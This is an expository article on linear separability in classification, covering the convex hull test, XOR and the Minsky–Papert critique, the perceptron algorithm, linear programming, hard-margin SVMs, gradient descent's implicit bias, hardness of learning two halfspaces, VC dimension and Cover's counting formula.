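# Linear separability as the standard target of classifiers: why it is used and where it fails

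## What linear separability is and how it became the standard case

A classifier is a rule that takes an input, such as an image or a row of measurements, and returns one of a fixed set of labels. Linear separability is a property of the data being classified. Two sets of points are linearly separable if a flat boundary can separate all the points in one set from all the points in the other. The boundary is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and a hyperplane in general. Learning theory takes separable data as its standard case, and most deep neural networks end in a layer that can only separate classes with hyperplanes.

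### Hyperplanes, halfspaces and margins

Each input is a vector x = (x₁, …, x_d) of d numbers, and each label y is either +1 or −1. A linear classifier consists of a weight vector w, also of d numbers, and a number b, called the bias. It computes the score w·x + b = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b and returns its sign. The points whose score is zero form a hyperplane. The vector w is perpendicular to the hyperplane and so determines its orientation, while b shifts it away from the origin. The region on one side of a hyperplane is called a halfspace, and so is the classifier that labels points by which side they are on.

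The classifier gets an example right when the label and the score have the same sign, that is, when

y(w·x + b) > 0.

A data set is linearly separable if a single choice of w and b satisfies this inequality for every example. Some texts, including *Linear Separability*, a chapter of an online course on neural networks, allow points of one class to lie on the hyperplane. This makes no difference for finite data, because a small change in b moves the hyperplane off those points.

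Suppose the points (2, 2) and (3, 1) have the label +1, and (0, 0) and (1, 0) have the label −1. With w = (1, 1) and b = −2.5, the scores w·x + b are 1.5, 1.5, −2.5 and −1.5, so every product y(w·x + b) is positive and the line x₁ + x₂ = 2.5 separates the classes. The vertical line x₁ = 1.5 also separates them, as do infinitely many other lines.

The slanted line is better than the vertical one because it has a larger margin, which is the distance from the line to the nearest data point. The distance from a point x to a hyperplane is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. This gives a margin of 1.5/√2, or about 1.06, for the slanted line and 0.5 for the vertical one. Margins depend on the units, since multiplying all the data by ten also multiplies the margin by ten. The usual remedy is to divide all the data by the length of the longest vector before measuring. Here that vector is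 (3, 1), with length √10, so the margins become about 0.34 and 0.16.

The bias b complicates proofs, but a standard trick removes it. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) explain in *Understanding Machine Learning* that one can add a coordinate with the constant value 1 to the front of every input and add b to the front of w. The score stays the same, and the hyperplane now passes through the origin of a space with one more dimension.

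### The convex hull test

Two finite sets A and B are linearly separable exactly when their convex hulls have no point in common. The convex hull of a finite set is the collection of all weighted averages of its points, with non-negative weights that sum to one. In the plane, it is the region enclosed by a rubber band stretched around the points. This test can also prove that no separating hyperplane exists, which trying hyperplanes one by one cannot do because there are always more to try.

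Suppose first that a hyperplane separates A from B, so that the score w·x + b is positive on A and negative on B. Any point p in the hull of A is a weighted average Σλᵢaᵢ of points of A. Because the weights sum to one, the score of p is Σλᵢ(w·aᵢ + b), which is positive because it is an average of positive numbers. Likewise, every point in the hull of B has a negative score, so the two hulls share no points.

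Now suppose that the hulls do not meet. Both are closed and bounded, so some pair of points, p in the hull of A and q in the hull of B, lies at the smallest possible distance, and that distance is greater than zero. Let w = p − q. Then every point u in the hull of A satisfies w·u ≥ w·p. To see why, imagine a u with w·(u − p) < 0 and move from p a small fraction t of the way towards u. The new point is still in the hull, and its squared distance from q is

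‖w‖² + 2t w·(u − p) + t²‖u − p‖²,

which is smaller than ‖w‖² when t is small enough. That contradicts the choice of p as a nearest point. The mirror-image argument gives w·v ≤ w·q for every v in the hull of B. Since w·p exceeds w·q by ‖w‖², the hyperplane halfway between, w·x = (w·p + w·q)/2, has A strictly on one side and B strictly on the other.

*What Perceptrons Can Compute*, another chapter of the same course, derives this second half from the separating hyperplane theorem of convex geometry. The direct argument is longer, but it also produces the boundary. In the four-point example, the nearest points of the two hulls are (2.5, 1.5) and (1, 0), and the line halfway between them is again x₁ + x₂ = 2.5. The hulls are about 2.12 apart, so the largest possible margin is about 1.06, which this line achieves.

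The statement can fail for infinite sets. For example, the region above the curve x₂ = 1/x₁ for positive x₁ and the region where x₂ is zero or less are both convex and never touch, but they come arbitrarily close to each other. No line has the two regions strictly on opposite sides.

### AND, XOR and how rare separable functions are

The smallest interesting cases are Boolean functions of two inputs, which assign 0 or 1 to each of the four corners (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) of a square. AND is 1 only at (1, 1). The convex hull of its positive class is that single corner, and the hull of the other class is the triangle on the remaining three. The two hulls do not meet, so a line can separate the classes. The weights w = (1, 1) with b = −1.5 define one such line, giving the corners scores of −1.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 0.5 in the order listed.

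XOR, short for "exclusive or", is 1 when exactly one input is 1. Its positive class is (0, 1) and (1, 0), its negative class is (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the two hulls are the diagonals of the square, which cross at (0.5, 0.5). No line separates them. The same conclusion follows from algebra alone. A separating line would need

b < 0, w₁ + b > 0, w₂ + b > 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b < 0.

Adding the two middle inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, but adding the outer two gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0. These cannot both be true.

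Minsky and Papert (1967), in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, gave these inequalities for the complement of XOR, then a second proof that extends to larger problems. XOR does not change when its inputs are swapped. If some pair of weights worked, the swapped pair would work too, and so would the average of the two pairs, in which both weights are equal. The score would then be a linear function of the number of inputs that are 1, so it could change sign at most once as that number increased, but XOR requires it to be negative at zero, positive at one and negative at two.

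Of the 16 Boolean functions of two inputs, all but XOR and its complement are linearly separable, but the separable share shrinks quickly as inputs are added. *What Perceptrons Can Compute* gives 104 separable functions out of 256 for three inputs, 1,882 out of 65,536 for four, and 94,572 out of about 4.3 billion for five, or roughly 0.002 percent. It is less clear how much this matters, because the count gives every labelling equal weight, including the vast majority that have no pattern, and the labellings people want a machine to learn are hardly a random sample.

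### From the perceptron to the 1969 critique

Linear classifiers became famous as a model of the brain. *The Perceptron* (Rosenblatt, 1958) described a hypothetical nervous system with three kinds of unit. Sensory units form a retina, and each is either on or off. Each association unit takes input from a random set of sensory units, adds up the excitatory and inhibitory impulses, and fires if the total reaches a threshold. Response units add up the output of the association units, and experience changes only how much each association unit contributes to that total. Rosenblatt called the analysis a "theory of statistical separability" and used probability because symbolic logic was poorly suited to networks whose exact wiring is unknown.

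Rosenblatt's team assembled the hardware version, the Mark I, in 1959. It connected 400 photocells at random to 512 association units, and only the weights between those units and its eight response units were adjustable. Each response unit was thus a halfspace over 512 random features. Textbooks now use "perceptron" for something simpler, a single halfspace with a rule that corrects w after each mistake.

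Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, at MIT, noticed that researchers knew a good deal about how such machines learn but had published almost nothing on what they can represent. In *Perceptrons* (1969), they modeled the machine as a weighted vote among partial predicates, each a yes-or-no test on the input figure. The machine answers yes if the weighted sum of the test results exceeds a threshold. Without limits on the tests, the machine could compute any property of the figure, because one test could compute that property by itself, so the interesting results come from restricting the tests. Minsky and Papert defined the order of a property as the smallest k for which the machine can compute it using tests that each depend on at most k input points.

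AND and OR have order 1, and XOR has order 2. Convexity has order at most 3, because a figure fails to be convex exactly when it contains two points but not the midpoint between them. Parity, which is whether the number of active points is odd, has the highest possible order, by the same averaging argument used for XOR. If each test depends on at most k points, averaging turns the score into a polynomial of degree at most k in the number of active points. For n points that polynomial must change sign n times, so k must be at least n, and at least one test must depend on the entire input.

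Their best-known result concerns connectedness, whether a figure is all in one piece. Suppose each test depends only on a patch of some limited diameter, and take a two-piece figure several diameters long. The figure can be drawn so that a certain change at the left end joins the pieces, a certain change at the right end also joins them, and making both changes leaves it in two pieces. No patch covers both ends, so the left change adds a fixed amount L to the vote and the right change adds a fixed amount R, whether or not the other change is made. Let s be the original total minus the threshold. To classify the original figure and the two with a single change correctly, the machine must have s < 0, s + L > 0 and s + R > 0. Then s + L + R > 0, so it wrongly classifies the figure with both changes as connected. This is the same contradiction as for XOR, with the two ends of the figure in place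 of the two inputs.

Minsky and Papert also warned in the book that separability in theory can be useless in practice. For some properties, the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest grows faster than exponentially with the number of input points, and in some cases so does the learning time. They still thought a perceptron could do well when someone had matched its tests to the task, as in Arthur Samuel's checkers program, and argued that "significant learning at a significant rate presupposes some significant prior structure".

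One motive for studying the linear case closely was that advances in many sciences had begun with a good theory of linear systems. There was also a statistical motive. In *Linear Separation and Learning*, Minsky and Papert (1968) showed that a halfspace is the best possible rule when the features are independent of each other within each class. The probability of a set of feature values is then a product, so its logarithm is a sum, and comparing two classes means comparing two weighted sums. They called this independence a "most stringent condition" and gave an example without it, in which one feature is a coin toss and another copies the toss in one class and reverses it in the other. The two features together identify the class with certainty, but only through an XOR, and either one alone is useless. More generally, they wrote that expecting linear methods to work at all means assuming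 that the classes form simple clouds with perhaps a little overlap. Most uses of a linear classifier still rely on that assumption, usually without stating it.

Many readers drew a broader conclusion from the 1969 book than its theorems support. The book proved that single-layer perceptrons cannot compute XOR, but the popular version, according to *Minsky and Papert's Analysis* from the same online course, was that neural networks cannot. Funding for neural networks fell for about fifteen years, and the book was one of several causes.

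### Two ways out, and the terms that go with them

Both ways around the XOR problem keep the hyperplane but change the vectors it separates. One is to use a fixed feature map, a function φ that turns each input x into a new vector φ(x), and apply a linear classifier to the result. For XOR, adding the product x₁x₂ as a third coordinate is enough. Somebody has to choose φ in advance, and *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016), describes designing features by hand as the dominant approach before deep learning, one that took decades of human effort for each separate task.

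A neural network instead learns φ from the data. A network is a chain of layers. A typical layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights, adds biases and applies a fixed nonlinear function to each coordinate. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations, and the vector of these activations is the network's representation of the input at that layer. Without the nonlinear functions, the whole chain would be a single linear map and again could not separate the XOR classes. The last layer, called the output layer, is linear and turns the final representation into one score per class. The network predicts the class with the highest score, so the boundary between any two classes is a piece of a hyperplane in the space of final representations. The earlier layers are called hidden layers because the training data do not specify their values.

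In learning theory, a concept class is a set of possible labelling rules, such as all halfspaces in the plane. The learner must find or approximate one of them. A loss is a number that measures how bad a prediction is, and training a classifier means adjusting its weights to make the average loss small. The zero-one loss counts mistakes. The logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b))), also depends on the size of the score w·x + b. It is about 3.05 when y(w·x + b) is −3, 0.69 at 0, and 0.05 at 3.

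*Understanding Machine Learning* names efficient learning as the foremost reason for the wide use of linear predictors. Across the wider literature, the case for preferring a linear separator rests on five claims:

- When a separating hyperplane exists, an algorithm can find one quickly.
- A linear classifier needs comparatively few examples.
- With a suitable feature map, a linear classifier can draw curved boundaries in the original space.
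- The output layer of a network is linear, so it can classify without error only if the final representations are linearly separable.
- People can inspect a linear classifier by reading its weights.

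## How a separating hyperplane is found

### The perceptron algorithm

The oldest method, the perceptron algorithm, absorbs the bias into w by appending a constant 1 to each example x. It starts with w = 0 and goes through the examples in turn. Whenever y(w·x) ≤ 0, it counts a mistake, even if the score is zero, and replaces w with w + yx. It stops after a full pass without mistakes. Each update raises y(w·x) by ‖x‖² for the example that caused it, but can lower y(w·x) for other examples.

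OR, which is 1 unless both inputs are 0, takes nine updates when the algorithm visits the corners in the order (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1):

| Update | Example | Label | Score before | New w |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (0, 0, 1) | −1 | 0 | (0, 0, −1) |
| 2 | (0, 1, 1) | +1 | −1 | (0, 1, 0) |
| 3 | (1, 0, 1) | +1 | 0 | (1, 1, 1) |
| 4 | (0, 0, 1) | −1 | 1 | (1, 1, 0) |
| 5 | (0, 0, 1) | −1 | 0 | (1, 1, −1) |
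| 6 | (0, 1, 1) | +1 | 0 | (1, 2, 0) |
| 7 | (0, 0, 1) | −1 | 0 | (1, 2, −1) |
| 8 | (1, 0, 1) | +1 | 0 | (2, 2, 0) |
| 9 | (0, 0, 1) | −1 | 0 | (2, 2, −1) |

The final scores are −1, 1, 1 and 3, and the boundary is the line x₁ + x₂ = 0.5. Five of the nine updates come from the single negative example, and none come from (1, 1).

Albert Novikoff proved in 1962 that the perceptron algorithm must stop if the data are separable. Garivier's lecture slides *Machine Learning 7* give a short version of the proof. If the data are scaled so that no vector is longer than 1, and some unit vector u separates them with margin γ, meaning that y(u·x) ≥ γ for every example x with label y, then the algorithm makes at most 1/γ² updates.

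The proof tracks two quantities. One is u·w, which starts at zero. Each update adds y(u·x) to it, which is at least γ, so after t updates u·w is at least γt. The other is the squared length of w, which an update changes to

‖w + yx‖² = ‖w‖² + 2y(w·x) + ‖x‖².

The middle term is zero or negative, because the algorithm updates only on a mistake, and the last term is at most 1. Each update therefore adds at most 1 to ‖w‖², so after t updates ‖w‖ is at most √t. Since u has length 1, u·w cannot exceed ‖w‖. Hence γt ≤ u·w ≤ ‖w‖ ≤ √t, which gives t ≤ 1/γ².

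The bound does not include the dimension or the number of examples, and it holds for any order of the examples. For OR, the longest vector is (1, 1, 1), with length √3. Dividing the data by √3 shrinks w by the same factor at every step and leaves the mistakes unchanged. The largest possible margin is then 1/(3√3), or about 0.19, so the bound is 27 updates.

A small margin makes the guarantee weak. A margin of 0.01 allows 10,000 updates, and one millionth allows a trillion. Garivier notes that the number of updates can grow exponentially with the dimension in the worst case, although the algorithm usually finishes quickly. It can need far fewer updates than the bound allows. For example, the points (1, ε) with label +1 and (1, −ε) with label −1, without a constant coordinate, have a margin of about ε, but the algorithm stops after two updates, at w = (0, 2ε), however small ε is.

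If the data are not separable, the algorithm never stops. On XOR, with the same order as before, the first pass takes w to (0, 0, −1), (0, 1, 0), (1, 1, 1) and back to (0, 0, 0), and every later pass repeats it. In a larger problem the cycle would be much harder to spot, and a long run could mean either that no separator exists or that the margin is tiny. After a million updates, Novikoff's bound rules out only separators with a margin above 0.001.

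### Separability as a linear program

Linear programming can tell these two cases apart. A linear program maximizes or minimizes a linear function of some unknowns, subject to linear inequalities. Here the unknowns are w and b, and each example contributes one inequality, y(w·x + b) > 0. Solvers need "at least" in place of "greater than", which is easy to arrange: given any separating w and b, dividing both by the smallest value of y(w·x + b) makes every product at least 1. The data are therefore separable exactly when the system

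y(w·x + b) ≥ 1 for every example

has a solution. Any solution will do, so the function to maximize can be the constant zero.

For OR, the inequalities are −b ≥ 1, w₂ + b ≥ 1, w₁ + b ≥ 1 and w₁ + w₂ + b ≥ 1, and the perceptron's answer (2, 2, −1) satisfies them all. For XOR, the last inequality becomes −(w₁ + w₂ + b) ≥ 1, and adding all four gives 0 ≥ 4, which is impossible. Farkas's lemma, a basic result about linear inequalities, guarantees that every unsolvable system has a weighted sum of its inequalities that cannot be true. The weights in that sum also yield a point that the two convex hulls share. For XOR the weights are all equal, so the shared point is the plain average of either class, which is the center of the square.

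Linear programming can find a separating hyperplane in time polynomial in the number of examples, the dimension and the number of digits in the coordinates, so a tiny margin slows it little. For example, coordinates with about fifty binary digits can produce a margin of 2⁻⁵⁰. The perceptron bound is then 2¹⁰⁰ updates, while a linear programming algorithm only has to handle fifty-bit numbers. Megiddo (1988), in *On the Complexity of Polyhedral Separability*, called it obvious that separability can be tested by linear programming, and so in polynomial time.

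This is the main computational reason for preferring halfspaces, and it applies to learning as well as to fitting data. *Learning Functions of Halfspaces* (Alman, Patel and Servedio, 2026) recounts that Blumer and colleagues used linear programming in 1989 to show that a polynomial-time algorithm can learn any halfspace from random examples. Whatever the distribution of the inputs, the algorithm returns, with high probability, a rule that is almost always right.

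Until very recently, the known polynomial-time algorithms for general linear programs needed more arithmetic operations when the numbers had more digits. In a strongly polynomial algorithm, the number of operations depends only on the number of unknowns and inequalities. *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity*, from October 2026, still described the existence of such an algorithm as an outstanding open question. OpenAI found one the following month, as Huiberts reported in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. The number of operations needed to decide separability therefore no longer has to depend on the margin, even indirectly.

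### The hard-margin support vector machine

Neither method so far ranks one separator above another. On the four points used earlier, (2, 2) and (3, 1) against (0, 0) and (1, 0), the perceptron processes the points in that order and stops after seven updates at the line x₁ + 3x₂ = 3. Its margin is 0.63 in the original units, well below the maximum of 1.06. Processing the points in a different order could give a different line.

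The hard-margin support vector machine, or SVM, picks the separator with the largest margin. Start from the same inequalities as in the linear program. If w is as short as they allow, the closest points have scores of exactly +1 or −1, and their distance from the hyperplane is 1/‖w‖. Making the margin as large as possible therefore means making w as short as possible:

minimize ‖w‖² subject to y(w·x + b) ≥ 1 for every example.

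The hard-margin problem is a quadratic program, which standard solvers handle efficiently. Every example must satisfy its constraint, so the problem has no solution when the classes overlap. The best w is unique, because if two different vectors of the same length both satisfied the constraints, their average would also satisfy them and would be shorter.

Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, call the examples that meet their constraint with equality support vectors. They show that w is a weighted sum Σαᵢyᵢxᵢ in which only support vectors have positive weights αᵢ. For the four points, the solution is w = (2/3, 2/3) and b = −5/3. The scores of (2, 2), (3, 1) and (1, 0) are 1, 1 and −1, so these three are support vectors, with weights 2/9, 2/9 and 4/9. The score of (0, 0) is about −1.67, and the solution would stay the same if that point were deleted or moved anywhere that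 keeps its score below −1. The weights also give the nearest points of the two convex hulls, which are (1, 0) and the midpoint of (2, 2) and (3, 1), because those two have equal weights.

Cortes and Vapnik used this property to handle large data sets in portions. Their procedure solves the problem for the first portion, keeps only its support vectors, adds the examples from the next portion that violate the current solution's constraints, and solves again. If any portion is inseparable, the whole set is inseparable too.

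One reason to choose the hyperplane with the widest margin is that it tolerates small measurement errors, because a new point that lies closer to a training point than the margin always gets that training point's label. This hyperplane also does not depend on the order of the examples or on a starting point. Cortes and Vapnik's main reason for choosing it was statistical, since it can classify new data well even in a space with a huge number of dimensions.

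The maximum-margin separator depends on the units of each feature relative to the others. Suppose the second coordinate of the four points was in centimeters and a researcher converts it to millimeters, multiplying it by ten. In the original units, the widest-margin line is now x₁ + 50x₂ = 27, which is almost horizontal. The conversion doesn't affect whether the data are separable, but it changes which separator has the widest margin. Choosing the maximum-margin separator therefore assumes that distances in the chosen coordinates are meaningful.

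### Logistic regression and the slow turn towards the maximum margin

Logistic regression chooses w to minimize the total logistic loss and does not explicitly maximize the margin. On separable data, no finite w minimizes this loss. If w separates the data, then 2w doubles every y(w·x), which lowers the loss on every example. As w is scaled up without limit, the loss approaches zero but never reaches it.

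In practice, people run gradient descent, which repeatedly moves w a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. For the logistic loss, each step adds every example to w in the form

η · yx / (1 + exp(y(w·x))),

where η is the step size. This is a softened perceptron update. An example with a badly wrong score counts almost fully, and one with a confidently right score counts very little but never zero, so the weights keep growing after the last training error has gone.

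Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out where they go. After t steps,

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the hard-margin SVM solution without a separate bias. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every data set and grows no faster than log log t for the rest. The direction of w therefore converges to the maximum-margin direction, from any starting point.

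Once all the scores are large, an example's contribution to a step is roughly exp(−y(w·x)). The examples with the smallest scores therefore contribute exponentially more than the others, and w becomes, in effect, a weighted sum of the closest points, which characterizes the SVM solution. The growth is logarithmic because, if w = gŵ, the support vectors have scores of size g and each step increases g by an amount proportional to exp(−g), so g grows like log t.

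The theorem assumes separable data and gradient descent with a fixed, sufficiently small step size, where each step uses all the examples. The loss must decrease smoothly towards zero and have an exponential tail, meaning that its slope shrinks like exp(−u) when u = y(w·x) is large. The logistic loss meets these conditions. Soudry and colleagues cite later work in which losses with polynomial tails did not lead to the maximum margin.

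The direction of w converges very slowly. After t steps, its distance from the limit shrinks like 1/log t, while the loss falls like 1/t. Going from a thousand steps to a million therefore cuts the loss about a thousandfold but only halves the error in the direction. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson et al., 2019) proved that, with a fixed step size, losses with exponential tails give the best rate within the family it studied. Larger steps that make up for the vanishing gradients improve the rate to log t/√t.

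Soudry and colleagues also warn that the growth of the weights can make the validation loss rise while the error rate falls. If the maximum-margin separator misclassifies even one validation example, the score on that example becomes ever more extreme, and the logistic loss on the validation set eventually grows like log t. They therefore recommend using the error rate, not the validation loss, to decide when to stop training.

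The treatment of the bias affects which separating hyperplane gradient descent converges to. Appending a constant coordinate makes b an ordinary weight, which is harmless for deciding separability, but gradient descent then ends up minimizing ‖w‖² + b², while the usual SVM minimizes only ‖w‖². For the four points, this moves the limit to x₁ + 2x₂ = 3 and reduces the margin by about a sixth, to 0.89.

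The second is the optimizer. Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, divides each coordinate's step by a running estimate of the size of its gradient plus a small constant ε (10⁻⁸ by default in the PyTorch library). While the gradients are much larger than ε, the coordinates tend to move by similar amounts whatever the size of their gradients. This favors the max-norm margin, which measures the size of w by its largest entry instead of its length. Once the gradients are much smaller than ε, Adam behaves like gradient descent. In *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, Fan and Szepesvári (2026) calculated that when the step size shrinks like 1/√t, the updates shift to this second behavior after a number of steps proportional to log²(1/ε), but getting close to the ordinary maximum margin takes a number of steps that grows like a power of 1/ε. At the default ε,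 few training runs are likely to last that long.

The four points show how much the choice of method matters, with margins in the original units:

| Method | Boundary | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perceptron, in the order above | x₁ + 3x₂ = 3 | 0.63 |
| Hard-margin SVM | x₁ + x₂ = 2.5 | 1.06 |
| Gradient descent on the logistic loss, in the limit | x₁ + 2x₂ = 3 | 0.89 |
| Max-norm margin, which Adam approaches first | x₁ + 4x₂ = 4 | 0.73 |

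Every one of these lines classifies the training points perfectly.

### Two halfspaces are already hard

Patel and Vempala (2026), in *Tight Bounds for Learning Polyhedra with a Margin*, call learning a single halfspace the archetypal "well-solvable" problem. Learning the intersection of two halfspaces is harder. The intersection is a wedge-shaped region, and a point is positive only if it is on the positive side of both hyperplanes. Fitting one to data is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in the class NP, including thousands for which none is known, and would prove that P = NP. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, but the question was still open in November 2026, according to Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026).

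The difficulty comes from the negative examples. A positive example must satisfy both halfspaces, which gives two linear inequalities. A negative example must violate at least one, but its label doesn't indicate which. Alman and colleagues trace this explanation, known as the credit assignment problem, to Eric Baum's 1990 work. If we knew which inequality each negative example violated, two linear programs could find the hyperplanes. Without that information, there are 2ᵐ ways to divide m negative examples between the two hyperplanes.

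Megiddo proved that deciding whether a suitable pair of hyperplanes exists is NP-complete. Blum and Rivest, in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, showed that the problem remains NP-complete even when every coordinate is 0 or 1. Their proof reduces set splitting, which was already known to be NP-complete, to this problem. Given a set and a list of its subsets, the task in set splitting is to divide the set into two parts so that no listed subset falls entirely within one part.

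Blum and Rivest turn each set-splitting problem into labelled points, with one coordinate per element of the set. The origin is positive. Each element gives a negative point, with a 1 in that element's coordinate and 0s elsewhere. Each listed subset gives a positive point, with 1s in its members' coordinates and 0s elsewhere. With elements 1, 2 and 3 and subsets {1, 2} and {2, 3}, the positive points are (0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), and the negative points are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1).

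A valid split gives two suitable halfspaces. Here {1, 3} and {2} works, and the corresponding halfspaces are

−x₁ + 3x₂ − x₃ > −1/2 and 3x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ > −1/2.

The first excludes the negative points for elements 1 and 3, the second excludes the one for element 2, and all the positive points satisfy both.

Conversely, two suitable halfspaces give a valid split. Each element goes in the part matching a halfspace that excludes its point, or in either part if both do. If a listed subset fell entirely within one part, a single halfspace, w·x + b > 0, would exclude the points of all its members. The origin is positive, so b > 0, and each member's weight must be −b or less. These weights add up to at most −b, so the halfspace would also exclude the subset's own point. But that point is positive, so this is a contradiction and the split is valid. A fast method for fitting two halfspaces would therefore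 solve set splitting quickly.

Megiddo showed that the problem can be solved in polynomial time when the dimension and the number of hyperplanes are both fixed. If the number of hyperplanes is part of the input, the problem is NP-complete even in the plane, where the hyperplanes are lines.

Accepting some errors does not make the general problem easy. Khot and Saket, in *On Hardness of Learning Intersection of Two Halfspaces*, considered data that an intersection of two halfspaces fits perfectly, and let the learner answer with any function of a fixed number of halfspaces. They showed that even then, no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably do noticeably better than guessing unless NP = RP, a randomized counterpart of P = NP that is also widely believed to be false. These results apply only to answers of a restricted form, so algorithms that use other kinds of rule might be faster. Alman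 and colleagues found the first such algorithm that runs in less than exponential time for arbitrary distributions, but its running time is still far from polynomial.

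## How many examples a linear classifier needs

A hyperplane that separates the training examples can still misclassify new inputs. Researchers usually study this risk by assuming that all examples come independently from one probability distribution and that some unknown halfspace determines every label. A classifier's error is the probability that it mislabels a fresh input from the same distribution. The learner has enough examples if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its classifier's error is at most ε, for every distribution and every labeling halfspace.

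### The VC dimension of halfspaces

A concept class shatters a set of points if it contains a rule for every possible labelling of them. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. For halfspaces in d dimensions it is d + 1.

The VC dimension of linear classifiers in d dimensions is at least d + 1, because they can assign any combination of labels to the origin and the d unit vectors eᵢ, where eᵢ has a 1 in coordinate i and 0s elsewhere. Let y₀ be the desired label of the origin and yᵢ that of eᵢ, each +1 or −1. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) gives the weights b = y₀/2 and wᵢ = yᵢ − b, which work for every choice of labels. The score is y₀/2 at the origin and yᵢ at eᵢ, so every sign is right.

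The upper limit follows from Radon's theorem, which states that any d + 2 points in d dimensions can be split into two groups whose convex hulls intersect. If one group is labeled +1 and the other −1, no hyperplane separates them, so halfspaces cannot shatter the set.

Radon's theorem itself takes only a few lines. Look for numbers αᵢ, not all zero, with

Σαᵢxᵢ = 0 and Σαᵢ = 0.

These are d + 1 linear equations in d + 2 unknowns, so a solution exists. Since the αᵢ sum to zero, some are positive and some negative. Put the points with positive αᵢ in one group and the rest in the other, and let β be the sum of the positive αᵢ. Moving the second group to the other side of the equation and dividing by β gives

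Σ(αᵢ/β)xᵢ = Σ(−αᵢ/β)xᵢ,

with the first group on the left and the second on the right. Both sides are weighted averages, so this point is in both hulls. For the corners (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) of the square, the solution is 1, −1, −1 and 1, which splits them into the two XOR classes.

A halfspace has d weights and a bias, so its VC dimension, d + 1, equals its number of adjustable parameters. The two numbers are often equal, but not always. *Understanding Machine Learning* gives the example of classifiers on the real line that label x by the sign of sin(θx), which have one parameter, θ, and infinite VC dimension.

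### From VC dimension to sample size

A rule with error above ε fits all N examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ᴺ, which is less than exp(−εN). If the class contained only M rules, the probability that any such rule fits them all would be at most M exp(−εN), and N = ln(M/δ)/ε examples would be enough to keep that probability at or below δ.

Infinitely many halfspaces produce only a limited number of labellings on any N points. For a class of VC dimension V, Sauer's lemma bounds that number by (eN/V)ⱽ once N is greater than V + 1. This bound grows as a power of N, and exp(−εN) eventually shrinks faster than any power of N grows. The full proof also compares the training sample with a second, imaginary sample so that only finitely many points matter.

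Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1989), in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, proved that any algorithm that returns a rule from the class consistent with all the examples succeeds when N is at least the larger of

(4/ε) log₂(2/δ) and (8V/ε) log₂(13/ε).

With ten features, V is 11. For an error of at most 10 percent with 99 percent confidence, the two expressions are 306 and 6,180, so 6,180 examples are enough. Higher confidence doesn't require more examples until δ falls below about 2⁻¹⁵³, when the first expression becomes the larger one. Halving the allowed error to 5 percent raises the number to 14,120. The same figures apply to the perceptron algorithm, linear programming and the hard-margin SVM, since all three return a consistent halfspace.

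Blumer and colleagues also proved a lower limit, which in this case is 42 examples for any learner. The gap between 42 and 6,180 makes the formulas a poor guide for planning an experiment. They are more useful for showing how the number of examples grows, because for a fixed error both limits become proportional to the dimension as it increases. With a thousand features, the limits are 783 and about 562,000.

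The lower limit grows with the dimension because of shattering. If a class shatters 2N points and the learner sees the labels of N of them, every labelling of the other N is still possible, so the labels it has seen carry no information about the rest.

The VC dimension can also give a much smaller sample size than counting rules. There are at least 2 to the power n(n − 1)/2 linearly separable Boolean functions of n inputs, so the argument for M rules gives a sample size that grows like n². The VC dimension V of these functions is at most n + 1, so the VC argument gives a sample size that grows roughly like n.

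All of this assumes that some halfspace fits perfectly. If none does and the learner aims to come within ε of the best halfspace's error rate, the number of examples needed grows like d/ε² instead of roughly d/ε.

### Cover's counting formula

Sauer's lemma gives only an upper limit on the number of labellings, but for halfspaces there is an exact count. It is simplest for hyperplanes through the origin. Let C(N, d) be the number of ways in which such hyperplanes can label N points in d dimensions. The points must be in general position, meaning that any d or fewer of them are linearly independent. Then

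C(N, d) = 2 × Σ (N − 1 choose k), with k running from 0 to d − 1.

The formula is usually credited to a 1965 paper by Thomas Cover, who had already proved it in a report for the US Air Force, *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (Cover, 1964). But in *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere*, Cover and Efron (1967) trace it to Jakob Steiner, who proved the cases of two and three dimensions in 1826, and Ludwig Schläfli, who later proved the general case. Steiner and Schläfli were counting the regions into which N hyperplanes through the origin divide space. The number of regions equals the number of ways a linear classifier can label N data points because each point x defines a hyperplane w·x = 0 in the space of weight vectors, and all the weight vectors in one region give the data the same labels.

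The proof adds one point at a time, and Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, sets it out clearly. Take N points and a new point z. Each separable labelling of the N points extends to z in either one or two ways. It extends in two ways exactly when some separating hyperplane passes through z:

- If one does, tilting it slightly puts z on either side without disturbing the other points.
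- If two separating vectors w and w′ give z opposite labels, some weighted average of them gives z a score of zero and still separates the other points.

A hyperplane through both z and the origin has w perpendicular to z. Its scores on the N points therefore depend only on their projections onto the (d − 1)-dimensional space perpendicular to z, so C(N, d − 1) labellings extend in two ways. Hence

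C(N + 1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d − 1).

A single point has two labellings, so C(1, d) = 2. No labelling is possible in zero dimensions, so C(N, 0) = 0. The formula then follows from Pascal's rule for binomial coefficients, (N − 1 choose k) + (N − 1 choose k − 1) = (N choose k).

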